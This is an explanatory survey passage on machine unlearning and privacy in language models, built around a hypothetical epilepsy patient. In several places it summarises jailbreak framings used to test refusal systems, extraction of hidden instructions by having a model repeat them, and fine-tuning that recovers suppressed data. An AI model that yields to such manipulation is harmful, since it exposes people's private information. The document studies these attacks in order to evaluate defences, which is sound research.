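Both losses include a question and an answer, but not who is asking. A developer could add the asker's identity to the question, then penalise the model for giving the diagnosis to an advertiser and reward it for giving the diagnosis to a neurologist. But that would no longer be unlearning in the strict sense, because a model retrained without Calder's data couldn't give her diagnosis to either of them, and so couldn't serve as the standard.

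### MUSE keeps the retrained reference and RWKU drops it

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, had models unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They score six things: whether the model recites the text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether anyone can tell that the text was in the training data, how well the model does on everything else, and how it copes with larger forget sets and with one request after another. Some of their results for news, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference text, look like this:

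| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions on them | Answers questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with practice on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model never saw the articles and still scored 33.1 on questions about them, since a sensible guess often shares words with the right answer. A score of zero is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong, but in MUSE, lower is better on these two measures. Yoon and colleagues object to this scoring. The model in the last row almost never recites the articles, yet it answers questions about them nearly as well as the original did. If the articles had been about Calder, the model could still reveal what they said about her, even though it would rarely quote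 them.

The third of the six criteria relies on *membership inference*, an attack that uses the probability a model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose records a developer removes from a diagnostic model. An attacker who can tell that the records were once there can link the patient to the disease. Unlearning the records too aggressively also reveals that they were there, because a text with an abnormally low probability stands out as much as one with a high probability.

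*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses no retrained reference model. Its targets are 200 famous people, who appear in so much training data that retraining without it is infeasible. It also provides no forget set, partly because nobody could find every passage from which a model learned a given fact, and partly because giving sensitive text back to a model could leak it again. Instead, the model generates text about the person, and the researchers apply the unlearning method to that text. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the benchmark, unlearning one famous person at a time.

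Jin and colleagues then use 13,131 prompts to test what the model still knows about the person, and always count a lower score as better. The result depends a lot on the form of the prompt. After they trained Llama 3 to say "I do not know the answer" about a person, its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had mostly learned to decline questions. Without a retrained model for comparison, there is also no way to tell how low a score should be.

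### Which other facts have to go?

Jin and colleagues chose people as targets because they think a person sets a clear boundary on what to forget, but their own example casts doubt on this. In it, a model that forgets Stephen King should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" might mean his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. To decide what the model should keep, Jin and colleagues took the pages linked from each person's Wikipedia page and filtered them by popularity and with GPT-4's help. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it makes the boundary depend partly on what Wikipedia's editors chose to link.

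Better drafting alone can't resolve this difficulty. Suppose a model knows that Calder brought a lawsuit and that the person who brought it has epilepsy. Together these facts reveal her diagnosis, so forgetting the diagnosis means forgetting at least one of them. If the model forgets that Calder brought the case, it can't tell anyone about her win. If it forgets what the case was about, employment lawyers lose a useful precedent. Both choices hide the diagnosis equally well, so somebody has to decide who should bear the loss.

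Defining the target as a set of documents avoids this choice, because the model has to lose whatever a model retrained without those documents would lack. But the diagnosis may survive. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on question-and-answer pairs and paraphrases of them, then unlearned only the originals. The models retained much of the information because of the paraphrases. They report the same problem in image models, even after retraining from scratch, and conclude that most methods fall short of the original definition of unlearning.

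That conclusion seems too strong, because retraining without a document can't fall short of a definition that uses retraining as its standard. Xu and colleagues have shown that removing a document doesn't remove everything that would have taught the model the same thing, which is the distinction Triantafillou and colleagues drew between untraining and unlearning. Xu and colleagues want to remove the influence of similar examples too, but they admit that it is hard to say exactly what "similar" means. Choosing which facts to forget then becomes a matter of choosing which documents are similar enough.

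### Facts about more than one person

TOFU gives only the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents. They have no profiles of their own, and the benchmark doesn't account for their preferences. Among real people, a fact about one person is often also about someone else. A photograph of Calder's family at the seaside shows four people, and if her epilepsy is hereditary, a post about it is also partly about her brother.

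Suppose the brother writes a blog about growing up in a family with epilepsy, which he hopes will help other families, and Calder wants a model to forget it. In Nissenbaum's scheme, the flow now has two subjects, who may reasonably want different things. A developer can remove Calder's name from the blog and keep the rest, but "my sister" will do little to hide her from anyone who knows the family. The developer can crop her out of the photograph or delete it for all four. The forget set is definite in each of these cases, but it is less clear whose request should be enough to create it.

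*TULIP* includes a test that comes close to this problem. The model learns about a set of sales contracts and has to forget the one between companies A and C, along with all 20 questions about it. A contract is a fact about both parties, but the task is the same whether A asked, C asked or they agreed. This hardly matters for a benchmark of technique, but a developer with a real request would need to know who was behind it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), lists the authority behind a request among the things the request should specify, along with the target, the systems it covers and a policy on later use.

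People who share data can also act together. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine a guild of romance novelists who discover that a company has trained on their books, hold a vote and all request deletion. They contrast this with patients in a medical study who don't know who the others are and have to decide alone. Calder's family could also vote, but her brother might object to letting three relatives delete his blog.

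### When other people's deletions expose someone

Benchmarks like TOFU mostly treat a deletion request as involving only one forget set and one model. But deletions change the model for everyone, including people who didn't request one.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* illustrates the danger with medians. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries: £30,000, £40,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £70,000. Alice, who earns the most, has her salary deleted. Under the paper's convention of taking the lower of the two middle values, the published median falls from £50,000 to £40,000. Alice has learned a colleague's salary by exercising her right to erasure. The company still met the retraining standard, since it would have published £40,000 if Alice had never taken part.

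The paper concedes that a median gives away somebody's salary even without deletions, so it adds a harder case. The company counts how often each item on a list occurs in its data, then publishes roughly how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It could publish this number once and still protect everybody's data with differential privacy. But suppose an attacker has contributed copies of every item in multiples of three. The attacker deletes two copies of some item, so that the remaining copies leave a remainder of 1. If someone else's data also contains the item, the total leaves a remainder of 2 and the published number goes up. By repeating this with different groups of items, the attacker can reconstruct nearly everything that other people contributed. A refined version of the attack needs control of only a small number of entries.

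This proves that the retraining standard permits such leaks, but it isn't evidence that language models have them, because nobody builds a chatbot to publish the data that remains after deletions. The paper proposes a different standard, under which someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions should learn no more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted items already revealed.

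Cianfarani and Cohen describe two hypothetical cases of how the problem might look with a language model. In the first, Alice tries a new chatbot, finds nothing troubling and doesn't request deletion. Over the next few weeks the developer processes other people's deletion requests, and the updated model starts to recite Alice's personal information. She can still ask for its removal. In the second, a company lets people test a model and request deletions before it publishes the weights. Bob tests it, finds nothing and makes no request. The company then processes all the requests at once and publishes a model that recites his information. Bob can do nothing about it, because anyone may already have downloaded the weights.

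Their own experiments measure how deletions harm the accuracy of image classifiers, so they don't show how often a Bob would turn up. But they cite an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and found that other examples then became vulnerable.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether connections between people can predict whose details are at risk when a model unlearns someone else's. The study used emails from the collapsed energy company Enron that an American regulator had made public. It had models unlearn some people's personal details and measured how far they forgot other details too. The network of who had emailed whom did not predict this forgetting (correlation −0.04). Whether two details pushed the model's weights in the same direction during training was a much better predictor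 (correlation 0.73). If a model forgets Calder's phone number, the details that fade along with it may therefore belong to strangers. The study measured unintended forgetting rather than exposure, but the people affected cannot foresee either.

### Forgetting that stays near the surface

Chen and colleagues also tested how thoroughly models forget. They applied 19 unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to the Enron details and to birthplaces and dates of birth from TOFU. They then compared the activity in each of the model's layers before and after unlearning. Most methods had mainly changed the final layers, which are closest to the output, and left the intermediate ones much as they were. They call this *shallow forgetting*.

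The difference between suppression and removal matters because someone who fine-tunes the model can bring the details back. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so a casual chatbot user couldn't do it. Chen and colleagues tried two improvements, one that chooses the forget examples more carefully and one that intervenes in several layers. Fine-tuning still recovered roughly 30% of the details. A developer can reasonably call such a method suppression, but calling it removal would mislead Calder.

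Chen and colleagues reject the membership test from MUSE. They care whether an attacker can extract a phone number, and in their experiments the membership test did worse than chance and barely changed after unlearning. Contextual integrity suggests that both positions are right, but for different kinds of training data. Learning that Calder's details were somewhere in a huge web crawl tells a stranger almost nothing, but learning that they were in data from an epilepsy clinic tells the stranger that she probably has epilepsy.

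### What a refusal score measures

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its system groups the forget set into topics, has a language model write a short refusal rule for each, and then discards the original examples. When a question arrives, the system checks whether it is close to one of the topics. If so, a language model uses the relevant rules to decide whether to refuse.

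The system refused more than 93% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking from the WMDP benchmark, but less than 4% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Gradient ascent cut one model's accuracy on MMLU from 75% to 24%, about the level of guessing, while a version of ICCU kept it at 73%. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights, but they still call the method unlearning.

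These figures show that the system recognises topics well. To test its robustness, Pan and Wang reworded the TOFU questions, translated them, and wrapped them in jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted character or ignore its instructions. The system still refused at least 94% of jailbroken questions about the forgotten authors. They explain that it responds to what a question means rather than how the user frames it.

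A developer wants a model to ignore the framing in a jailbreak, but "I'm treating this patient" is framing too. None of the variations tested changes who is asking, or why, in a way that would change the right answer. The same is true of RWKU, where one kind of adversarial prompt has the model play a historian or a scientist, and a low score is still the goal. TOFU and MUSE ask their questions without any framing. A test of context would ask for Calder's diagnosis once on behalf of her neurologist and once for an advertiser, and a system that ignored who was asking would fail one of the two.

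Ignoring what people type about themselves may still be the better policy, as ignoring court records can be, but a 93% refusal rate can't show that it is.

### The case for deleting data taken without consent

So far Calder has objected to what a model might tell people. Suppose instead that she objects to a company copying her posts from a patients' forum, where she had written about her seizures to help other patients, and using them to build a product. She doesn't mind what the model might tell people, because the lawsuit made her epilepsy public years ago.

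Unlearning suits this complaint very well. The flow Calder objects to has a sender (the forum), a recipient (the company), a subject (Calder herself), an information type (her posts about her health) and a transmission principle (copying without permission). All five are fixed because the flow has already happened, so nobody has to guess who will ask the chatbot about her or decide what her diagnosis implies. The forget set is whatever reached the company through that flow, and the right standard is a model that was never trained on it.

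The remedy hasn't failed if the retrained model still outputs that Calder has epilepsy because a newspaper reported the case. The information came from another source, which she may or may not object to. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* summarises a definition called deletion-as-control, which captures much of this idea. After a deletion, the company's internal state should look as it would have if Calder had never contributed her data but everyone else had behaved as though she had. This gives her back control of what she contributed, but not of what other people learned from it.

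Consent is only one of many transmission principles in Nissenbaum's theory, so a flow without consent isn't always wrong. Calder would therefore have to show that the forum's norms rule out this kind of copying. The company will reply that the posts were public, but patients who write for one another have a good case that selling a product was never part of the arrangement.

Besides changing the model, the company would have to delete its stored copy of the posts, or it could train on them again. Since the approximate methods do so poorly against a retrained reference model, she might have to insist on retraining. Finding the data should be easier than in the earlier cases. A company that kept records of the sites it copied can look up everything from one forum, but it could hardly find every passage that hints at her diagnosis.

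Even a perfect output filter would not resolve this complaint, because the company would still have the posts and would still profit from whatever its model had learned from them.

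## Forgotten facts that return in the prompt

Suppose the company retrains its model without any text about Calder's epilepsy. She later pastes a letter from her neurologist into the chatbot and asks what a sentence means. The model can discuss her diagnosis because language models can use information in a prompt even if it wasn't in their training data. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they disagree about whether it is a problem for unlearning.

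### Rebuilding a forgotten concept from its parts

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) treat it as a problem when a prompt gives a model knowledge that its developer removed or that the model never had. They call this "ununlearning". They consider developers who want a model to be unable to do something, such as help build a weapon, and explicitly exclude privacy.

The paper's main example is a model that knows that something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer decides that nobody may use the model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. But the model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove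 "striped", but then the model would get zebras wrong.

In simplified notation, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the model after unlearning, $x$ a question about tigers and $c$ the definition that the user adds. The user has undone the unlearning if

$$\hat M(c, x) \approx M(x).$$

A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the retraining standard allows at best a model that was never trained on tigers, and that model can read the user's definition too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filters that continually check for attempts to reintroduce the knowledge. They acknowledge that filters have limits too, partly because the harm in a request can depend on its context. A developer could instead train the model to treat a topic as forbidden, but would have to foresee every harmful use, and a refusal can reveal to a malicious user which items are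 worth pursuing.

The paper presents an argument with no experiments, and the strength of that argument depends on how well a model reasons from what it reads, an ability that has improved a lot since 2024. The argument applies much better to concepts than to facts about a person. A user can define a tiger with words the model already knows, but the model can't infer from general knowledge of neurology that Ruth Calder has epilepsy unless someone types that fact, or strong clues to it, into the prompt.

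### When the owner supplies the fact

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning damages *contextual utility*, the ability of a model to answer sensibly about removed material when a user pastes it into the prompt. The paper considers harmless but protected material, such as a book chapter or a user's own records. The law may require a developer to remove this material from the model's parameters, but users still expect the model to work with it when they supply it themselves.

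The researchers taught two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, about TOFU's fictional authors, then made the models unlearn ten of them. They asked each question about those ten both alone and with a passage containing the answer. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong, and it agreed with a human marker on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

The six unlearning methods included gradient ascent, a version of it that also trains on the retain set, and NPO. The other three work as follows:

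- DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.
- RMU pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes text from the forget set.
- UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted answer probabilities and does not directly penalise the original answer.

On Gemma, all six unlearning methods made the model worse at using a passage in its prompt. RMU and both versions of gradient ascent left it with almost no correct answers. DPO left it with 56%, NPO with 81% and UNDIAL with 82%. On Qwen, UNDIAL did little harm, but the other methods cut performance by 13% to 100%.

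In one case, the passage said that an author named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. When asked where she grew up, the Gemma model that had unlearned her with NPO answered Tokyo, and the RMU version produced meaningless syllables.

Peng and colleagues think the unlearning penalties also affect prompts that contain the forgotten facts. NPO lowers the probability of an answer given the question, and this seems to happen even when the prompt states the answer. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text, so the representation of the same words is also scrambled when they appear in a passage. This explanation fits the pattern of results, including UNDIAL's milder effect, but they leave a fuller theoretical analysis to later work.

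Their remedy adds a third term to the usual objective. With $L_F$ for the loss on the forget set and $L_R$ for the loss on the retain set, training minimises

$$-\lambda_f L_F + \lambda_r L_R + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q,c)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a question about a forgotten author, $c$ is a passage that answers it, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that after reading the passage, the original model gives "Karachi" a 90% chance and "Tokyo" 10%, while the unlearned model has these the other way round. The divergence is then about 1.76, and it falls to zero as the two models come to agree. The new term applies only when a passage accompanies the question, so the model can learn to use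 the fact when it is there without recalling it otherwise.

They added the term to three of the methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the forgotten authors, before and after the change:

| Model | Method | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 81 → 98 | 19 → 25 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0 → 99 | 0 → 1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 82 → 98 | 39 → 38 |
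| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 84 → 95 | 14 → 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 5 → 97 | 0 → 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 97 → 98 | 38 → 39 |

With the passage, the average rose from 54% to 98% on Gemma and from 62% to 97% on Qwen. Performance on everything else hardly changed.

The last column shows that adding the new term slightly weakens forgetting. A higher number there means that the model has forgotten less, and with NPO it rose by six points on both models, the most that Peng and colleagues allowed when they chose how heavily to weight the term. The rise isn't very surprising, since the extra training shows the model the forgotten facts again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that developers who need strict removal put less weight on using supplied text.

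The repair also works less well on messier text. When the researchers buried the fact in a long, partly invented paragraph, RMU got 61% right with the new term and 1% without the term. Neither model has more than eight billion parameters, and the researchers leave long documents and extended conversations for future work.

The retraining standard supports Peng and colleagues here. A model that had never seen Calder's data could read her neurologist's letter as easily as anyone else's, so a model that produces gibberish when her name appears has lost more than the standard requires. A stranger who notices that this happens only with sentences about her could also infer that she asked for her data to be deleted.

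One of Peng and colleagues' tests closely resembles the tiger example. The passage explained an author's given name, middle name and surname separately, and the model had to give the full name. The model with the new term combined them correctly. Peng and colleagues count this as a success, but Shumailov and colleagues would see the same ability as the reason unlearning fails.

### Marking what to withhold

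Calder's clinic might want a single model that discloses her epilepsy to her neurologist but not to an advertiser. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) similarly want a company's model to answer employees and trusted partners but withhold confidential information from outsiders.

In their method, the prompt itself lists what to withhold, between a pair of special markers. If the markers enclose "Paris" and the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot". If they enclose "Japan", it should answer the question normally. Let $u$ be the marked word, $q$ the question and $r$ the ordinary answer. Fine-tuning minimises

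$$L = -\sum_{\text{answer marked}} \log P_\theta(\text{forgot} \mid u, q) \;-\; \sum_{\text{answer not marked}} \log P_\theta(r \mid u, q).$$

The model has to learn the general rule, because the test questions use marked words that it did not see marked in training. Takashiro and colleagues trained on questions about real authors, then tested on other questions about authors and on general facts about the world. They report these percentages:

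| Model | Authors: withheld when marked | Authors: correct otherwise | World facts: withheld when marked | World facts: correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85 | 80 | 92 | 43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 | 80 | 90 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 75 | 46 | 74 |

On the unfamiliar subject, the Llama models withheld reliably but gave fewer than half of the answers they should have given. Mistral instead gave more than half of the answers it should have withheld. The scores for authors are all multiples of five, so they probably come from a small number of questions. Still, fine-tuning clearly did something that instructions alone could not, because all three models scored zero on every measure when the researchers only explained the rule in the prompt.

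Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and its final step turns the last layer's activity into word probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would produce if it stopped there. With "Paris" marked, the lens still showed "Paris" in the middle layers, and "Forgot" replaced it only in the last layer.

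They describe this as models that "pretend to forget". The logit lens can't detect the intention that phrase suggests, but the answer is still there. It is less clear how often this happens. They also scored how many layers ranked the correct answer first, and after fine-tuning this score was at most 0.06 for facts about the authors, compared with up to 0.42 for world facts. The Eiffel Tower may therefore be an unusually clear example.

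This is suppression, but the clinic needs suppression if its model is to go on answering the neurologist.

The experiments don't test the part about insiders and outsiders. They vary the marked word but not the person asking, so some other system has to recognise the advertiser and add the markers. That system would also have to write "epilepsy" into the advertiser's own conversation, where a user could read it by persuading the model to repeat its instructions. OpenAI's blocklist has a similar weakness.

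### Erasing the fact and refusing as well

Existing unlearning methods that change the weights can make a model produce nonsense when a user mentions something forgotten, while those that only train or prompt a refusal leave the fact in the model. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by combining erasure with refusal.

They need a way to tell whether the model still has an answer to a question. Before a model chooses its next word, it gives each word $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$. Yang and colleagues combine these scores into a single number, the free energy:

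$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v / T},$$

where $T$ is a constant that they set to 1. In a vocabulary of three words, scores of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, because one word stands out. Scores of 0, 0 and 0 give about −1.1. Low energy is meant to indicate that the model has an answer, and high energy that it is guessing.

Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set until there is a clear gap between them. When the model answers a question, the system averages the five highest energy values in the answer. If the average is above a threshold, the system replaces the answer with a polite refusal that refers to the question.

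Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Scores of 10, 10 and 10 give an energy of about −11.1, lower than in the first example, although the model gives all three words the same probability. The method works because training creates the gap, so energy may be less informative about text unlike anything in the training data.

After Llama 3.1 8B had unlearned 20 authors in the TOFU benchmark, the system recognised every question about them, even under attacks designed to stop it refusing. A rival method that puts sample refusals in the prompt recognised 78% before an attack and 31% after. The system scored 8.7 out of 10 for the quality of its replies to questions about the forgotten authors, while NPO scored 1.0.

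Yang and colleagues also briefly retrained models on books the models had unlearned. On a scale where 100 is perfect recitation, their model's score rose from 0 to 13, while models trained with the other methods they compared ended between 28 and 69. Some of the increase may be ordinary learning, since even a model that had never seen the books would learn something from them.

Calder would get a clear refusal instead of nonsense about Tokyo, which is an improvement. But she wants help with her letter, and it is hard to predict whether she would get it. If the model confidently copies "epilepsy" from the letter, the energy should be low and the system should answer. If training has raised the energy wherever her name appears, the system will refuse. The robustness tests cover French translations, jailbreaks and retraining, but not a prompt that supplies the forgotten fact.

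### The same diagnosis in three flows

These studies seem to disagree about whether a model should use a forgotten fact, but they have different flows in mind. Applied to Calder, the flows look like this:

| | Calder pastes her letter | Her manager pastes it | An advertiser asks the clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Calder | The manager | The clinic, through its model |
| Recipient | The chatbot company | The chatbot company | The advertiser |
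| Subject | Calder | Calder | Calder |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | Her own choice, for help reading it | Without her knowledge, to argue against promoting her | On request, for marketing |

Peng and colleagues want a model to work properly in the first column. Takashiro and colleagues want it to withhold the diagnosis in the third column but still give it to the clinic's staff. These views are compatible because the sender and the transmission principle differ, even though the content is the same.

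The second column is closest to the problem Shumailov and colleagues raise, but their case is simpler. A developer who wants nobody to get help with a weapon doesn't care who supplied the definition or why. The norm forbids every flow of information, so any prompt that restores the ability is a failure.

How much the model adds also matters. A user who defines a dangerous concept in a sentence may get back pages of instructions they couldn't have written, whereas Calder's manager gets back a diagnosis he already knew.

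For the same reason, a pasted letter is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that researchers should test every path by which somebody could recover the information. They found that forgetting varied substantially with the language and script of the question. A model that reveals Calder's diagnosis in Polish after denying any knowledge of it in English has retained the diagnosis, whereas a model that summarises a letter containing it is using what the user supplied.

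### The model can't check who is typing

The table assumes that we know who pasted the letter, but the model has only the text. If Calder and her manager send identical prompts, the model has to treat them alike, as a content-only rule would. A name in the prompt doesn't reliably distinguish them, because the manager can also write "I am Ruth Calder" at the top.

Asking the model to judge users' claims about who they are is risky. In one exchange in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a model first rejected a user's claim to be its developer, then later accepted it without receiving any credential. A company can instead have its own software supply a label with the user's role, as in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), where users can't edit the label but can try to imitate it. This only helps if the software has identified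 the user, which a public chatbot's software often hasn't.

This matters less than it might seem for pasted text, because the manager already has the diagnosis and a refusal can't keep it from him. Refusing could only make his memo slightly harder to write, and it would also stop Calder from understanding her own letter. The manager's offence is how he uses the diagnosis, and use is the parameter Datta wanted to add to Nissenbaum's five. A model might sometimes detect this misuse from the request, since "explain this letter" and "give me reasons not to promote this woman" are different prompts, whoever sends them.

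Unlearning still protects Calder from people who are only guessing. Suppose her neighbour types "Ruth Calder has epilepsy, doesn't she?" A model that learned the diagnosis in training may confirm it. Unlearning removes the information the model would need to do so, although it may still repeat the claim so fluently that the neighbour thinks it has been confirmed. Peng and colleagues train models to rely on the passage in the prompt, so a developer who uses their method should also make sure that the model's replies include the source of the information.

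Search is a harder case for their approach. Many chatbots look up documents and insert them into the prompt before the model answers, so a passage need not come from the user. Peng and colleagues mention such systems, and their added term rewards the model for using a passage wherever it came from. If a stranger asks about Calder and the search tool finds a newspaper report of her lawsuit, the model will read it and tell the stranger about her epilepsy. The stranger didn't know this, so the model has disclosed it, even though its weights contain nothing about her.

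The company can't tell Calder from her manager, but unlike the model, it can use its own software to determine whether a passage came from the user or the search tool. It could let the model discuss anything that users paste in and still leave certain pages out of searches for Calder's name, much as Google does when it delists a link. To get around this, a user would have to find the article themselves and paste it in.

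The company also has to decide what to do with the letter afterwards. Calder shared it to get an explanation, which doesn't imply permission to train on it. If the company trains its next model on its chat records, the letter she shared will put her diagnosis back in the training data.

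## Facts a model infers without having been trained on them

At a party, a priest remarks, without naming anyone, that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. Another guest then mentions that he was the first person to confess to the priest, so anyone who heard both remarks now knows that this guest is a murderer. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison told this story in 1980, and Nissenbaum retells it in her 2019 article.

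Suppose the guest wants a listener to forget the murder. Forgetting either his remark or the priest's would be enough, as with the two facts about Calder's lawsuit that together reveal her diagnosis. But neither remark is an obvious thing to forget, because the guest's doesn't mention a crime and the priest's doesn't mention the guest. With a language model, one of the two facts may be in the user's prompt, and the other may be general knowledge that the model learned from thousands of strangers.

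### Do the rules for the ingredients cover the result?

Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data. A shopping habit is higher-order than the receipts it is inferred from, but lower-order than a pregnancy inferred from the habit. The department store Target became notorious for working out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Those customers may have accepted that the store knew what they bought, but not that it knew they were pregnant.

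She asks whether the privacy norms for lower-order data also cover what someone infers from it. Companies tend to assume that they do. A medical insurer that buys a fitness company's records of weight and step counts, for example, treats its predictions about customers' hearts as no more restricted than the step counts. Common sense suggests instead that the norms for the inferred fact should cover the data. If pregnancy is confidential, perhaps the rules for pregnancy should also apply to purchases of vitamins and toiletries.

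Nissenbaum adopts neither as a general rule. Logic and statistics determine whether an inference is sound, but she would judge the resulting information flow by the same test as any other. She points out that the ingredients of a fertiliser bomb are individually harmless, which does not make the bomb acceptable. Concern about the product can still justify rules for an ingredient. In 2011 the American government proposed registering people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate, but did not propose banning it.

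This seems right but hard to apply, because a norm needs an information type and raw data may not have a meaningful one. A mouse click isn't health information until someone works out that it was part of a search for syphilis. Nissenbaum acknowledges the difficulty, and in 2019 she was working with Datta and two others on adding the *origin* of information to the theory. Requests to forget have the same weakness, since "Forget Calder's diagnosis" doesn't cover a remark about her giving up driving unless someone has already connected the remark to the diagnosis.

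### A diagnosis from other people's data

Calder's case can show how a retrained model might still reveal someone's health, as Bogen and colleagues warned. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any text about her. The model has still learned from other people that those with epilepsy often stop driving and avoid night shifts. Her manager, who in this version doesn't know the diagnosis, describes an employee who suddenly gave up driving, asked to come off nights and went blank for a minute in a meeting. Let $E$ mean that the employee has epilepsy, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the three clues. If the clues are independent of one another once we know whether someone has epilepsy, then

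$$\frac{P(E \mid c_1, c_2, c_3)}{P(\text{not } E \mid c_1, c_2, c_3)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{P(c_i \mid E)}{P(c_i \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

Suppose one employee in a hundred has epilepsy, and the three clues are 10, 5 and 8 times as common among employees with epilepsy as among the rest. Together, the clues raise the odds that an employee has epilepsy from 1:99 to 400:99, a probability of about 80%. No single clue would raise the probability above 10%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it can learn the same associations.

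The answer depends on clues from the manager and ratios from strangers' data, so deleting Calder's data changes it about as little as removing one patient changes the results of a large survey. Retraining can only exclude information that a developer can find in the training data. Bogen and colleagues contrast such information with *latent* information, the patterns that a model learns across many examples.

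No forget set about Calder would stop the inference, because it doesn't depend on training data about her. To stop it by changing the training data, the developer would have to remove what other people wrote about epilepsy and driving. Those people haven't asked for that, and the model could no longer warn a new patient that she may have to stop driving. The manager could also restore the missing knowledge by pasting in a page from a medical website, as in the "ununlearning" argument.

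The inference may also be wrong. On these numbers, one in five employees who fit the description don't have epilepsy, and a manager who believes the model may pass them over too.

Bogen and colleagues also give an example from copyright. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It therefore resembles a model retrained without unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, yet it draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request. Some of the licensed pictures are people's own photographs that show the character, for example at Disney World.

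This is a less pure case of inference, because Mickey Mouse did appear in the training data. A developer could add the holiday photographs to the forget set, but would then have to decide whether to include fancy-dress costumes and other cartoon mice. To stop the model from inferring Calder's diagnosis, the developer would have to remove much of its knowledge of neurology.

### Guessing attributes from ordinary writing

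In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example from the paper, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

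GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the attributes, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. A guess counted as correct if it agreed with the researchers, who had read the same comments and could also search the web and see which forums the comments came from. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match careful human readers at about a hundredth of the cost, but not that it could find things they would miss. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found almost nothing beyond common quotations and web addresses, so unlearning the comments would probably have made little difference to their guesses.

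Removing explicit personal details helped less than one might expect, because it left indirect clues in the text. After a commercial tool deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes tested, deletion cut accuracy by 41 percentage points in the cases the human readers had found easiest and by 8 points in those they had found hardest.

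GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer profilers score about the same on other datasets. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) report 86.7% on SynthPAI, a synthetic benchmark with eight attributes, and 84.6% on the PANDORA dataset. Their system's advantage is that it cites the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions, so a user could rewrite the few posts that reveal her income and leave years of other writing alone. Those posts are the closest thing to a forget set for an inferred fact, but she has to change them before anyone copies them. Removing them from a model's training data wouldn't stop someone from pasting them into a prompt.

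### Putting a name to the clues

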